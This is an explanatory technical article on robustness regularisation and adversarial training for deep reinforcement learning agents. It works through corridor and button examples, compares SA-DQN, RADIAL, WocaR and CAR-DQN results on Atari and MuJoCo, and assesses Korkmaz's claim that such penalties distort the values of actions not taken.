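# Robustness training and generalisation in reinforcement learning agents

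## What robustness, generalisation and transfer mean for a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent may play a video game, steer a simulated robot or write text. Most current agents use neural networks, an approach called deep reinforcement learning.

A trained agent can score very highly in its training environment and then fail when something small changes, such as a few pixels, the weight of a limb or the grip of a floor. Robustness training alters the training procedure so that such changes do less harm. Some now argue that it also removes abilities an agent needs in unfamiliar environments, while others present it as a way to acquire those abilities. Judging this argument requires defining the terms, because "robustness" and "generalisation" each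 cover several properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

### States, actions, values and penalties

A robot moves along a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger on square 4. The robot's position is the *state*, and its *actions* are left, right and stay. Reaching the charger gives a *reward* of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. In this example, γ is 0.9.

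The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write it as Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where s is the starting state, a the first action and rₜ the reward t steps later. Suppose the policy is always to go right. On square 3, going right gives a reward of 10 immediately, so its value is 10. Staying delays that reward by one step, so its value is 9. Going left delays it by two, so its value is 8.1. The robot goes right, but it also holds estimates for the two actions it will not take. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, calls these *counterfactual values*, and much of her case against robustness training concerns them.

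A table can hold the values for four squares, but a video game has far too many states for that. A neural network estimates the values instead, and training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its error. In deep Q-learning, a standard method, the error is the difference between the network's current estimate and a target. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. On square 2, going right gives no reward and leads to a square with a value of 10, so the target is 9. If the network's estimate is 7, training raises it towards 9.

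A *regulariser* is an extra term in that loss:

loss = prediction error + κ × penalty

The constant κ sets how much the penalty counts towards the loss. For example, version A of a network might have an error of 1.0 and a penalty of 3.0, while version B has an error of 1.4 and a penalty of 0.5. With κ at zero, A has the lower loss. With κ at 0.5, the losses are 2.5 for A and 1.65 for B, so training moves towards B, even though B fits the training data less well. This can be an acceptable trade-off, and engineers add regularisers throughout machine learning because the closest fit to the training data is often a poor fit to other data.

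The penalty can apply to almost any property of the network. *Leveraging weights signals* (Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2025) uses a term that predicts from the network's weights how well the agent will do in environments it has not seen. The penalties at the centre of the dispute penalise changes in the agent's preferred action when its input moves by at most a small distance, ε. Other robustness methods leave the agent's loss unchanged and train the agent against the worst version of its environment. *Robustness regularisation* here covers both approaches, and *standard training* ("vanilla" in many papers) means the same algorithm without the addition.

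### Faulty sensors, slippery floors and weak motors

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. The corridor robot can illustrate each kind.

With a perturbed observation, the robot stands on square 3 but its sensor reads square 2. The policy receives a false state, s̃ = D(s), while the corridor is unchanged. With altered dynamics, the sensor works but the floor is wet, so "right" sometimes moves the robot two squares and sometimes none. The probability of each next state, given the current state and action, now differs from that in training. With a disturbed action, the policy picks "right" but the motor does something else. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study two versions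 of this, in which an adversary either replaces the agent's action with probability α or adds a perturbation to it. Gu and colleagues also allow for corrupted rewards.

Disturbed actions and altered dynamics overlap. If a robot's motor fails to respond to the command "right" one time in ten, the robot faces the same planning problem as it would in a corridor where "right" works nine times in ten. Perturbed observations are harder to treat as altered dynamics, because the agent must then act without knowing where it is.

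A small sensor error doesn't change which action is best, so a policy that ignores it does well, but a wet floor may change the best action, and a policy that carries on as before may then do badly. Two states that call for different actions can also look almost alike, so an agent that treats every small difference in its input as noise will sometimes ignore one that should change its action.

Disturbances also vary in their source. Random noise does not depend on the agent's weaknesses, whereas an adversary picks the most damaging disturbance from an *uncertainty set*, such as every image within distance ε of the true one, or every body mass within a fifth of the normal value. The *clean score* is the return in the training environment without disturbances. The *attacked score* is the return when an adversary perturbs the agent's inputs within the allowed distance. A high attacked score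 is evidence of robustness to that adversary at that distance, but little evidence of robustness to other kinds of change, such as a wet floor.

### Four different costs

Suppose that robustness regularisation does have a price. Authors who write of a trade-off may have any of four prices in mind.

A *lower clean score* is the simplest. The agent does worse at the very thing it practised.

A lower score in unseen environments is a loss of zero-shot generalisation. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formalises this with a *context*, which is a level number or a list of physical settings that stays fixed during an episode and can change between episodes. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another. "Zero-shot" means that it gets no further training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand.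 This case matters in practice because, as *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) points out, learning during deployment may be unsafe or too expensive.

*Slower learning when training continues* is a loss of transfer, the reuse of old learning in a new setting. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the environment (its states, actions and physics) from the task (chiefly its reward). A robot that has learned to reach the charger might next have to patrol the same corridor, which is a new task in the same environment. Even with a perfect clean score on the first task, it may learn the second slowly. Transfer is positive if earlier training speeds up later training. In the paper, "interference" refers to cases where competing goals degrade performance.

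The remaining drawback is less adaptation during an episode. An agent with a memory of recent steps can detect that its feet are slipping and change its gait without changing its network's weights. Kirk and colleagues allow this in zero-shot tests if it happens within a single episode. Robust methods often have a different aim. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) describes the goal of robust reinforcement learning as one policy that works across various perturbed environments. Such a policy could have a memory, but it could also use a single cautious gait on every floor.

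The following numbers are invented. They describe two agents that differ only in whether their training included a robustness term.

| Measure | Standard training | Robustness regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 100 | 92 |
| Average score in unseen environments | 55 | 63 |
| Further steps needed to learn a new task | 2 million | 5 million |
| Reward per minute on a slippery floor, start and end of episode | 4, rising to 9 | 6, staying at 6 |

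The robust agent's clean score is 8 points lower than the standard agent's, but its score in unseen environments is 8 points higher, so whether robustness training helps depends on which scores are compared. The standard agent is probably the better choice for retraining, because it learns the new task in less than half the steps. On the slippery floor, the robust agent starts ahead but the standard agent adjusts and overtakes it, so the better choice depends on how long the episode lasts. Another method could show the opposite pattern, with a better clean score and worse behaviour everywhere else.

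### The generalisation gap

Many papers summarise generalisation in one figure, the *generalisation gap*:

gap = average return in training environments − average return in unseen environments

For the invented agents above, the gap is 45 under standard training and 29 under robustness regularisation. The agent with the smaller gap also has the better unseen score, but this is a coincidence, because a small gap does not require a good score. A useless agent that presses buttons at random and scores 10 everywhere has a gap of zero, as Kirk and colleagues note of random policies in general.

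Less extreme cases are more likely to mislead. Suppose a regulariser reduces the standard agent's training score from 100 to 75 and leaves its unseen score at 55. The gap between them falls from 45 to 20, even though neither score has improved. This is a particular risk with robustness regularisation, because a term that conflicts with minimising the prediction error can easily lower the training score. The gap is also not meaningful if the unseen environments are easier than the training ones or give rewards on a different scale.

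Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the generalisation gap, the difference between an agent's training and test scores. Benchmarks rarely resemble the place where an agent will be used, and a user may reasonably prefer an agent whose performance shifts little over one with a higher but more fragile score. They recommend looking at performance in the test environments first and treating the gap as supplementary. That seems right, and it suggests finding both scores when reading a paper before giving any weight to the difference.

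### What Atari, Procgen and MuJoCo can test

Most of the evidence in this field comes from three families of test.

Atari, formally the Arcade Learning Environment, is a set of old console games. The agent receives the screen as pixels and picks from a small set of joystick moves. In the usual protocol it trains and is scored on the same game, so the generalisation gap is zero by construction. To learn more, researchers must alter the game. They usually alter the picture, by adding an adversary's perturbation or by blurring, rotating or brightening the frame. This is a good test of robustness to changed observations. The rules and layout generally stay the same, although some games have alternative modes that change them.

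Procgen, from OpenAI, is a suite of arcade-style games with generated levels. In CoinRun, for example, the agent jumps over obstacles and traps to reach a coin, and each numerical seed produces a different level. The standard protocol trains the agent for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels, then scores it on the full range of levels. Because the levels differ in layout and appearance but share the same physics and goal, Procgen directly tests zero-shot generalisation to new levels. Kirk and colleagues criticise it for using a single seed to control all the variation in a level. An experimenter can show that an agent fails on new levels but cannot easily isolate the feature that causes the failure.

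MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and the usual tasks involve making a simple robot hop, run or walk. The agent typically receives joint positions and speeds rather than images. Researchers again usually score the agent in its training environment, but here they can adjust the physics one setting at a time. Gu and colleagues vary mass, torso length, gravity and wind; in one example they lengthen the torso from 0.3 to 0.5. Because the settings are explicit, researchers can test values inside the training range separately from values outside it. MuJoCo suits questions about altered dynamics and disturbed actions, but when the agent receives no images, these tasks cannot test how it handles unfamiliar scenery.

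Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary the observations, but only 19 vary the dynamics. Their explanation is that rearranging or recolouring objects is generally easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

### The dispute

In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ezgi Korkmaz, a critic of robustness training, classifies methods for improving generalisation by what they modify during training: the rewards, the observations, the transition probabilities or the policy's choice of action. A separate class, algorithmic generalisation, covers changes to the training algorithm itself, including many regularisers. An experimenter can also test a trained agent by applying any of the first four modifications and recording the return.

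Her scheme is broader than the one Kirk and colleagues use. It includes "base generalisation", which compares the returns that two policies earn in the same environment after the same amount of training. She counts this as generalisation because an agent meets new states even in a familiar game. Kirk and colleagues leave that case out and require the test environments to differ from the training ones. "Generalises better" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

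Korkmaz argues that certified adversarial training techniques "block generalization capabilities" of standard agents. Adversarial training exposes the agent to disturbances chosen to worsen its performance, and the certified kind aims for a mathematical guarantee that no input change smaller than ε will alter the preferred action. In the survey, she bases this claim on her own Atari experiments with changed images, in Korkmaz (2023), *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. Her 2026 paper proposes that the penalty causes this effect by corrupting the values of actions not taken.

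Other authors start from nearly the opposite premise. Schott and colleagues present adversarial training as a way to prepare agents for unknown changes in their environment. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets two agents against each other so that neither learns to rely on irrelevant image features, and tests the idea on Procgen. Tessler and colleagues suggest that robustness to disturbed actions acts as an implicit regulariser.

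These positions conflict less than they appear to, because each could be correct about its own setting. Korkmaz's claim concerns penalties on small input changes, and her survey supports it with altered Atari images. Tessler and colleagues study disturbed actions in MuJoCo, and the dual-agent paper studies new Procgen levels. Differing results would be consistent with the view of Kirk and colleagues, who think it unlikely that any method can improve generalisation in every setting and warn that gains in some settings could bring losses in others.

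Korkmaz also complains that researchers who propose robust training methods rarely run the generalisation tests that others have devised. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to her own broad wording, because changing the images in a familiar game cannot show how certified training affects an agent on a new level, under new physics or while it is learning a new task.

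## Penalties that keep an agent's choice fixed under small input changes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model behind most of the penalties that Korkmaz criticises. In this model, called a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, an adversary shows the agent a false state ν(s), from a set B(s) of allowed disturbances, in place of the true state s. In the paper's Atari experiments, B(s) contains every image in which each pixel differs from the true one by at most ε = 1/255, roughly one step of brightness.

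Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack can lower the return by at most α × D. Here D is the largest difference, over all states and allowed disturbances, between the agent's action probabilities on the true input and on the false one, and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward. They therefore penalise such differences during training.

The limit is very loose, though. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action has D = 0 if no disturbance changes its action in any state, and D = 1 otherwise. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is 19,802, while no policy can earn a return above 100. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing if disturbances can still change the agent's action in a few states.

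### The SA-DQN penalty

SA-DQN is the version for deep Q-learning. It adds a *local-invariance penalty*, which raises the loss when a small input change threatens the agent's preferred action:

penalty(s) = max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

The network ranks action a\* highest on the undisturbed input. The inner maximum runs over every disturbed input ŝ in B(s) and every action a other than a\*, so it gives the largest lead over a\* that any other action can have. The constant c is small and positive.

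On square 3, the corridor robot's network prefers "right". In this example, which uses invented values for the disturbed inputs, the value of "left" always stays too far below that of "right" to affect the result.

| Input | Value of right | Value of stay | Lead of stay over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Disturbed, A | 9.6 | 9.3 | −0.3 |
| Disturbed, B | 9.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 |

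An adversary would choose B, because the robot then stays where it is. The penalty is 0.3. If c is 0.5, training can keep lowering the penalty until "right" leads by at least 0.5 on every allowed input. The penalty is then −0.5, and a wider lead does not lower it further. Without this clipping, training could keep reducing the loss by driving the values apart, even if they then predicted returns less accurately.

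Even with clipping, the penalty depends only on the gap between two values. Training can widen the gap by raising the value of "right" or lowering that of "stay", and the penalty doesn't keep either value accurate. It also holds the network's current choice of action fixed when that choice is wrong. The next section covers the effect on the values of actions not taken.

Robots with continuous controls have no short list of actions to rank, so Zhang and colleagues penalise the largest change in the motor command that a disturbance to the input can cause.

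### Searching for the worst input, or bounding it

The inner maximum is hard to compute because a typical Atari input has 84 × 84 pixels, too many for a program to try every combination of small changes. One way to approximate it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the penalty and clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD finds an input that increases the penalty, but it may not find the worst one.

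The alternative is to calculate bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every allowed input. RADIAL (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. According to *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), it uses interval bounds and penalises overlap between the possible values of the current action and those of the other actions.

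A very small network is enough to show the calculation. It has one input, x = 0.5, which an adversary can move by 0.1, and two hidden units:

h = max(0, 2x − 0.6) and g = max(0, 1 − x)

value of right = 5 + 3h + 2g

value of stay = 5 + h + 2g

On the undisturbed input, "right" is worth 7.2 and "stay" 6.4. Interval propagation passes lower and upper bounds through each layer. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then h lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and g between 0.4 and 0.6. The value of "right" then lies between 6.4 and 8.0, and that of "stay" between 6.0 and 6.8. These intervals overlap by 0.4, which a simple overlap penalty would add to the loss. Once the overlap is gone, the choice is *certified*, meaning that no allowed input can change it.

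In this network, however, no allowed input can change the choice even now. The interval calculation combines the highest h with the highest g, but h rises with x while g falls, so they never peak at the same x. The true value of "right" ranges from 6.8 to 7.6, while "stay" is always worth 6.4. The network is penalised anyway, so training may flatten its responses more than safety requires.

Set-based training reduces this waste by tracking how the units vary together. Wendl, Koller and colleagues represent the disturbed inputs as a *zonotope*, a shape with a centre and a list of directions in which it can stretch (*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024, since published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*). In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.1β, where β is any number from −1 to 1. Then h = 0.4 + 0.2β and g = 0.5 − 0.1β. The value of "right" becomes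 7.2 + 0.4β, and the β terms cancel in the value of "stay". Both ranges are exact here, but in a larger network they become somewhat too wide again wherever a unit may or may not switch off.

Wendl and colleagues apply this kind of penalty to continuous control, where an *actor* network outputs a motor command and a *critic* network estimates its value. They pass the whole set of disturbed states through the actor to get a set of possible commands. The centre of that set is trained as usual to increase the return. A second term penalises the logarithm of the set's width, so training also shrinks the range of commands an adversary can cause. One variant, SA-PC, penalises only the actor's set, and another, SA-SC, can penalise the critic's as well.

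### Small errors that add up

These penalties all apply to one input at a time. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that this ignores the consequences of a changed action. In their example, one of two routes home passes close to a bomb. Both routes are safe without an attack, but a tiny deviation on the one near the bomb is fatal.

Their method, WocaR, estimates a *worst-attack value*, the return an agent would get if an adversary interfered at every future step. WocaR trains a second network on a target that assumes the worst next action instead of the best:

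target = reward + γ × min Q(s′, a′)

The minimum covers only the actions a′ that the adversary can trick the current policy into taking in the next state s′. Bounds on the policy network determine which actions are included. These may include a few that no real disturbance could produce, so the estimate may be too low.

Suppose a disturbance on square 3 of the corridor can make the robot choose "stay" instead of "right". Under the ordinary values, one delay lowers the return from 10 to 9, but an adversary can repeat the disturbance at every step so that the robot never reaches the charger. The worst-attack value of "stay" must satisfy v = 0.9 × min(10, v), and the only solution is zero. A penalty based only on the gap between ordinary action values would understate this weakness.

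WocaR then trains the policy towards actions with both a high ordinary value and a high value under the worst attack. It also penalises the policy for changing its choice under small input changes, most heavily in states where the choice matters most. Unlike earlier methods, it doesn't train a separate attacking agent, which would need its own experience of the environment. Liang and colleagues tested WocaR on a simulated walking robot, which learned to lower its body. They report 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best method that trains an attacker, with about half the training samples.

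### Three states where the best policy fails

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an agent cannot both be robust and score highly when not under attack. It has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. (The supplement lists different transitions, but its rewards and calculated values fit only the ones given here.) The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can make any state look like any other.

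Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from state 1 and then stays in state 2 forever. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any start. The adversary can reduce this value to 0 by making state 1 look like state 2, so the agent stays and earns 0, and making states 2 and 3 look like state 1, so the agent moves on and again earns 0.

False observations cannot affect a policy that ignores its input. Flipping a coin in every state earns 0.5 per step on average, for a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Always staying has a value of 100 from state 2 or 3 but 0 from state 1. Always moving on earns a reward once every three steps, so its value from state 1 is 1/(1 − 0.99³), or about 33.67. The first reward comes one step later from state 3, which gives 33.33, and two steps later from state 2, which gives 33.00.

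| Policy | Clean value from states 1, 2, 3 | Attacked value from states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best undisturbed policy | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Coin flip | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |

No policy has the highest value under attack from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3 under attack, the agent must always stay, whatever state it observes, but it then earns nothing from state 1, where the coin flip earns 50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an optimal robust policy does not always exist. This conclusion depends on requiring one policy to be best from every starting state. If policies were compared by their average value over three equally likely starting states, always staying would average 66.7 and beat the coin flip.

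Here, an agent with a single preferred action per state can fully satisfy a local-invariance penalty only by taking the same action in every state. Both policies that do this have a lower average clean value than the best undisturbed policy.

### When robustness need not cost anything

Li and colleagues argue that an allowed disturbance rarely turns a state into one with a different best action. Their *consistency assumption* is that this never happens. If it holds, a policy that takes the best action for the input it receives also takes the best action for the true state. The best policy without disturbances is then also the best policy under attack, so robustness need not lower the score on undisturbed inputs.

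Standard Q-learning already aims for that policy, yet agents trained with it collapse under attack. Li and colleagues blame the way training measures error. Standard training in effect minimises the average prediction error, or *Bellman error*, over the states the agent visits. Suppose a network is exactly right on 99% of inputs and wrong by 5 on the rest. Its average error is only 0.05, but if every state has a bad input within ε, an adversary can always reach one. Li and colleagues proved that in some environments this can happen however small the average error becomes.

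In this example the largest error is 5, which makes the problem obvious. If the true value of "right" exceeds that of "stay" by at least 1 on every nearby input, keeping all errors below 0.5 is enough to preserve their order. This is why CAR-DQN, the paper's method, minimises the largest Bellman error rather than the average.

A program cannot check every state in practice, so CAR-DQN takes a batch of recorded steps and, for each one, looks for the nearby input on which the network's value is furthest from the target. It gives more weight to steps with larger errors, and a constant λ controls how much more. At λ = 0 only the worst step counts, while at λ = ∞ all steps count equally.

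The results only partly fit the theory. On the game RoadRunner, λ = 0 comes closest to minimising the largest error, yet its clean score was 25,160, compared with 49,500 for λ = 1. Equal weights scored 40,890 clean and 36,760 under a PGD attack. Training on the ordinary average error, with no search for bad inputs, scored 0 under attack. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from searching around each state, with a further gain from emphasising the worst steps.

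The consistency assumption fails in the three-state example, where the adversary can swap states that need different actions. It also fails within ε of any boundary where the best action changes, such as the distance at which a car should start to brake. On Atari it is plausible at ε = 1/255, because changing each pixel by at most one brightness level cannot hide a ball or a car. The assumption is more likely to fail when ε is larger or when a sensor gives nearly the same reading in two different situations.

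Li and colleagues estimate that the exceptional states occupy a volume of about ε^d, where d is the number of input dimensions, which is practically zero for an image. This estimate suits isolated points, but around a continuous boundary the exceptional states form a strip whose volume shrinks only in proportion to ε. Even a small volume can contain the few states that decide the outcome of an episode.

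The follow-up paper by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, builds the assumption into the definition of a new decision process, in which the adversary can use only disturbances that leave the best action unchanged. The paper extends the approach to continuous control and repeats the conclusion that robustness need not reduce performance in undisturbed environments. It treats the difference between the new process and the original model as negligible. This is again a claim about the environment, so it has to be checked for each one.

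Even when a proof shows that one policy has both the best undisturbed return and the best worst-case return, training may have trouble reaching it, because the update that improves one return can point against the update that improves the other. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe this conflict in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, which studies disturbed actions rather than disturbed inputs. They adjust both updates when the conflict occurs.

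### Clean and attacked scores

The newest results come from set-based training. Wendl and colleagues tested small networks on tasks such as balancing a pendulum and flying a simulated quadrotor, and calculated a guaranteed lower limit on the return under any attack within ε. Their agents kept such a guarantee for disturbances up to 9 times larger than other methods allowed. Agents trained against particular attacks resisted those attacks but had no better guarantees than standard agents. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that SA-PC, the most robust variant under large disturbances, can do worse than standard training when the disturbance is small or absent. Its quadrotor flies more slowly and reaches the goal later.

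These guarantees need an accurate model of the system, and current verification tools cannot handle MuJoCo's physics. For Atari the evidence consists of scores under specific attacks, plus the share of actions that bounds can certify. Li and colleagues (2024) compared the whole Q-learning family at ε = 1/255. On BankHeist, a game of robbing banks in a maze, they found:

| Method | Clean score | Score under PGD attack | Actions certified |
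|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0% |
| SA-DQN, trained with PGD | 1,249 | 966 | 0% |
| CAR-DQN, trained with PGD | 1,307 | 1,243 | 0% |
| SA-DQN, trained with bounds | 1,236 | 1,232 | 99.1% |
| RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 98.2% |
| WocaR | 1,315 | 1,312 | 98.7% |
| CAR-DQN, trained with bounds | 1,350 | 1,348 | 97.4% |

The attack severely degrades the standard agent's performance but barely affects the agents trained with bounds. Without the attack, SA-DQN with bounds scores about 6% below the standard agent, while RADIAL and CAR-DQN with bounds score about 2% above it. Li and colleagues reimplemented WocaR, so its row may understate the original method's performance.

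The effect of robustness training on clean scores (those without an attack) varies more in other games. In RoadRunner, the standard agent scored 41,492 clean and 0 under attack. SA-DQN scored 33,380 clean and 20,482 under attack with PGD, and 46,372 and 44,960 with bounds. CAR-DQN with PGD scored 49,700 and 43,286. Depending on the method, the clean score ranged from about 20% below the standard agent's to about 20% above it. In Freeway, the standard agent's clean score was 33.9. SA-DQN with bounds scored 30.0 both clean and under attack, while the PGD version scored 33.6 clean and 23.4 under attack.

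Some of the gains may come from extra training, since the robust agents started from a standard agent trained for 6 million steps and then trained for 4.5 million more. The scores' margins of error also measure variation between episodes, which is little help in predicting how a second training run would turn out. The 2% differences on BankHeist are weak evidence of a benefit, but they count against the idea that robustness always lowers the clean score.

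The original 2020 results for SA-DQN are similar. On BankHeist, the agent trained using bounds scored 1,235 without attacks and 1,232 under attack. In the same results, simply attacking the agent during training worked badly. A DQN agent attacked on half its training frames scored 1,126 without attacks and 9 under attack.

On MuJoCo tasks, the penalty sometimes raised the clean score. Zhang and colleagues added it to PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, the clean score rose from 5,271 to 6,624, and the score under the strongest attack rose from 884 to 6,074. They suggest that the penalty helps on Humanoid because the task has a large state space and is hard to learn. On Walker2d, training with bounds lowered the clean score slightly, from 4,620 to 4,487, but raised the attacked score from 914 to 2,076.

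An agent's score under attack also depends on which attack is used. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the standard PPO agent scored 1,799 under an older attack and 734 under the strongest one in the paper. An agent trained with the penalty and bounds scored 3,698 and 1,224 under the same two attacks. A score under attack is therefore only an upper limit on what the agent would earn against the best possible adversary.

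All of these scores come from the environments the agents trained in. In the Atari comparisons, the attack also stays within 1/255, the same distance that training covered. None of the tables includes a new level, altered physics or a second task to learn (RADIAL's results on Procgen levels are covered later, with the tests of visual change). An agent that had learned to ignore a faint detail that was useless in its own game but important on another level could get the same clean and attacked scores as one that still noticed it.

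## What the penalties do to the values of actions not taken

Clean and attacked scores depend only on the actions an agent takes. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Korkmaz examines the values an agent's network gives to the actions the agent does not take. She argues that standard training ranks these actions in roughly the right order, and that local-invariance penalties scramble the order and inflate the value of the preferred action. In her view, an agent whose ranking is scrambled has lost skills it needs to reason and generalise.

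Korkmaz has fairly good evidence that the order of the action values goes wrong, but much weaker evidence that generalisation suffers as a result, because the paper doesn't test this. The conference's listing for the paper has the abstract but no reviews, and a search in October 2026 found no published reply from the developers of the methods she criticises.

### Two states and a straight line

Korkmaz's first theorem concerns linear models, in which an action's value changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. Her example has two actions and two states, whose inputs lie a distance of 1 apart. If the adversary can move an input by ε = 0.05, the true values are:

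| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Action 1 is better in state 1, but only by 0.005 (the theorem sets this lead at ε/10). Now take an input that lies a fraction x of the way from state 1 to state 2. A linear model that matches all four true values must give

value of action 1 = 0.005 + 0.795x

value of action 2 = x

The two lines cross at x = 0.024. The adversary can reach x = 0.05, so it can make the agent choose action 2 in state 1. No linear model of this example can be both exact and robust.

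Korkmaz then describes a linear model that is robust but inexact. It raises the values in state 1 to 0.8 for action 1 and 0.7 for action 2, so the value lines for the two actions cross a third of the way along, much farther than the adversary can move the state. The agent still prefers the correct action in state 1, but it values that action at 0.8, which is 160 times the true value of 0.005.

Nearly all of this overestimate is unnecessary. Raising the value of action 1 from 0.005 to 0.011 and leaving everything else exact moves the crossing point to 0.052, which is out of reach. Lowering the value of action 2 from 0 to −0.006 has the same effect without any overestimate. The theorem proves that a robust linear model must contain some error here, but the error can be about a hundred times smaller than the one in the proof.

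Even the small error comes from using a linear model. A neural network can be nonlinear, so it can keep the values at 0.005 and 0 for every input near state 1 and change them further away. The distance between the theorem's two states is 20 times the furthest the adversary can move an input. The example therefore satisfies the consistency assumption of Li and colleagues, under which no allowed disturbance turns a state into one with a different best action. A flexible enough network could be both exact and robust, as their theory predicts.

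### How wrong values can lower the loss

A flexible network could still learn wrong values if training favours them, and Korkmaz's second main result is an example in which the penalty does. The example has two states and three actions. It can be pictured as a light that is either red or blue, above a red, a blue and a grey button. Pressing any button switches the light to the other colour. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, pressing the button that matches the light earns 0.01, pressing the grey button earns −0.88 and pressing the remaining button earns −0.89.

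An agent that always presses the matching button earns 0.01 at every step, which is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 in total. Pressing grey once and then playing correctly is worth −0.88 + 0.99 = 0.11. Pressing the wrong colour once instead is worth 0.10, so grey is a slightly better second choice.

The agent's input is three numbers, one for each button. Under a red light, they are 1 for red, 0.10 for blue and 0.11 for grey. Under a blue light, the red and blue numbers swap. The model multiplies each number by a weight to get that button's value, so every value is exact when all three weights are 1.

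If an adversary can move the input a distance of up to 0.1, its most damaging move under the red light lowers the red number by 0.071 and raises the grey number by the same amount. The grey number is then 0.749 below the red one, so the penalty is −0.749.

Now raise the weights for red and blue by 6% and lower the weight for grey by 6%:

| Under the red light | Exact weights | Distorted weights |
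|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 1 | 1.06 |
| Value of grey | 0.11 | 0.1034 |
| Value of blue | 0.10 | 0.106 |
| Penalty | −0.749 | −0.804 |
| Average squared prediction error | 0 | 0.0024 |

The model now overestimates the value of red, the best action, and wrongly ranks blue above grey. The penalty has still fallen, because the gap between the estimated values of red and the second-highest action has grown.

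The total penalty across both states falls by 0.111, while the prediction error rises by only 0.0024, so the distorted model has the lower total loss. In *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz proves the general version, with symbols in place of these numbers.

The proof compares the exact model with one distorted model. It shows that exact values do not always minimise the loss, but not how far from exact the values will be after training or how common such environments are.

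### Clipping and a smaller penalty weight

Zhang and colleagues clip the penalty in SA-DQN so that it can't fall below −c, but Korkmaz's proof leaves this out. If c is 0.5, the exact model and the distorted model both have a penalty of −0.5. The distorted model still has the larger prediction error, so the incentive to distort disappears. The same is true for any c below 0.749, and Zhang and colleagues describe c only as a small positive constant.

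RADIAL's penalty has a similar limit. According to the supplement, it falls to zero once the lower bound on the preferred action's value exceeds the upper bound on every other action's value by a fixed margin.

Korkmaz's proof also gives the penalty the same weight as the prediction error. Zhang and colleagues used weights of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 in their Atari experiments. At 0.02, the reduction of 0.111 in the penalty shrinks to 0.0022, slightly less than the 0.0024 that the distortion adds to the prediction error. A distortion of 5% instead of 6% would still swap grey and blue, and it would lower the loss at this weight, because it takes 0.0019 off the weighted penalty and adds only 0.0017 to the prediction error. At a weight of 0.01, no distortion of this form lowers the loss if it is large enough to swap them.

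These objections defeat the example, but a small change to it restores the effect. Suppose the two inferior buttons are nearly as good as the matching one, with grey worth 0.81 and the wrong colour 0.80. The exact model's penalty is now −0.049, far from the clipping point. Raising the red and blue weights by 1% and lowering the grey weight by 1% takes the penalty to −0.059 and swaps the order of the two inferior buttons. At a weight of 0.02, the distorted model gains 0.0004 and loses 0.0001, so it scores better than the exact model even with clipping.

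Clipping limits the distortion to states where the agent's preferred action is only slightly better than the alternatives, but such states are probably common in Atari. With γ at 0.99, an action that only wastes one step lowers the value by about 1%, and many moves in a maze can be undone on the next step.

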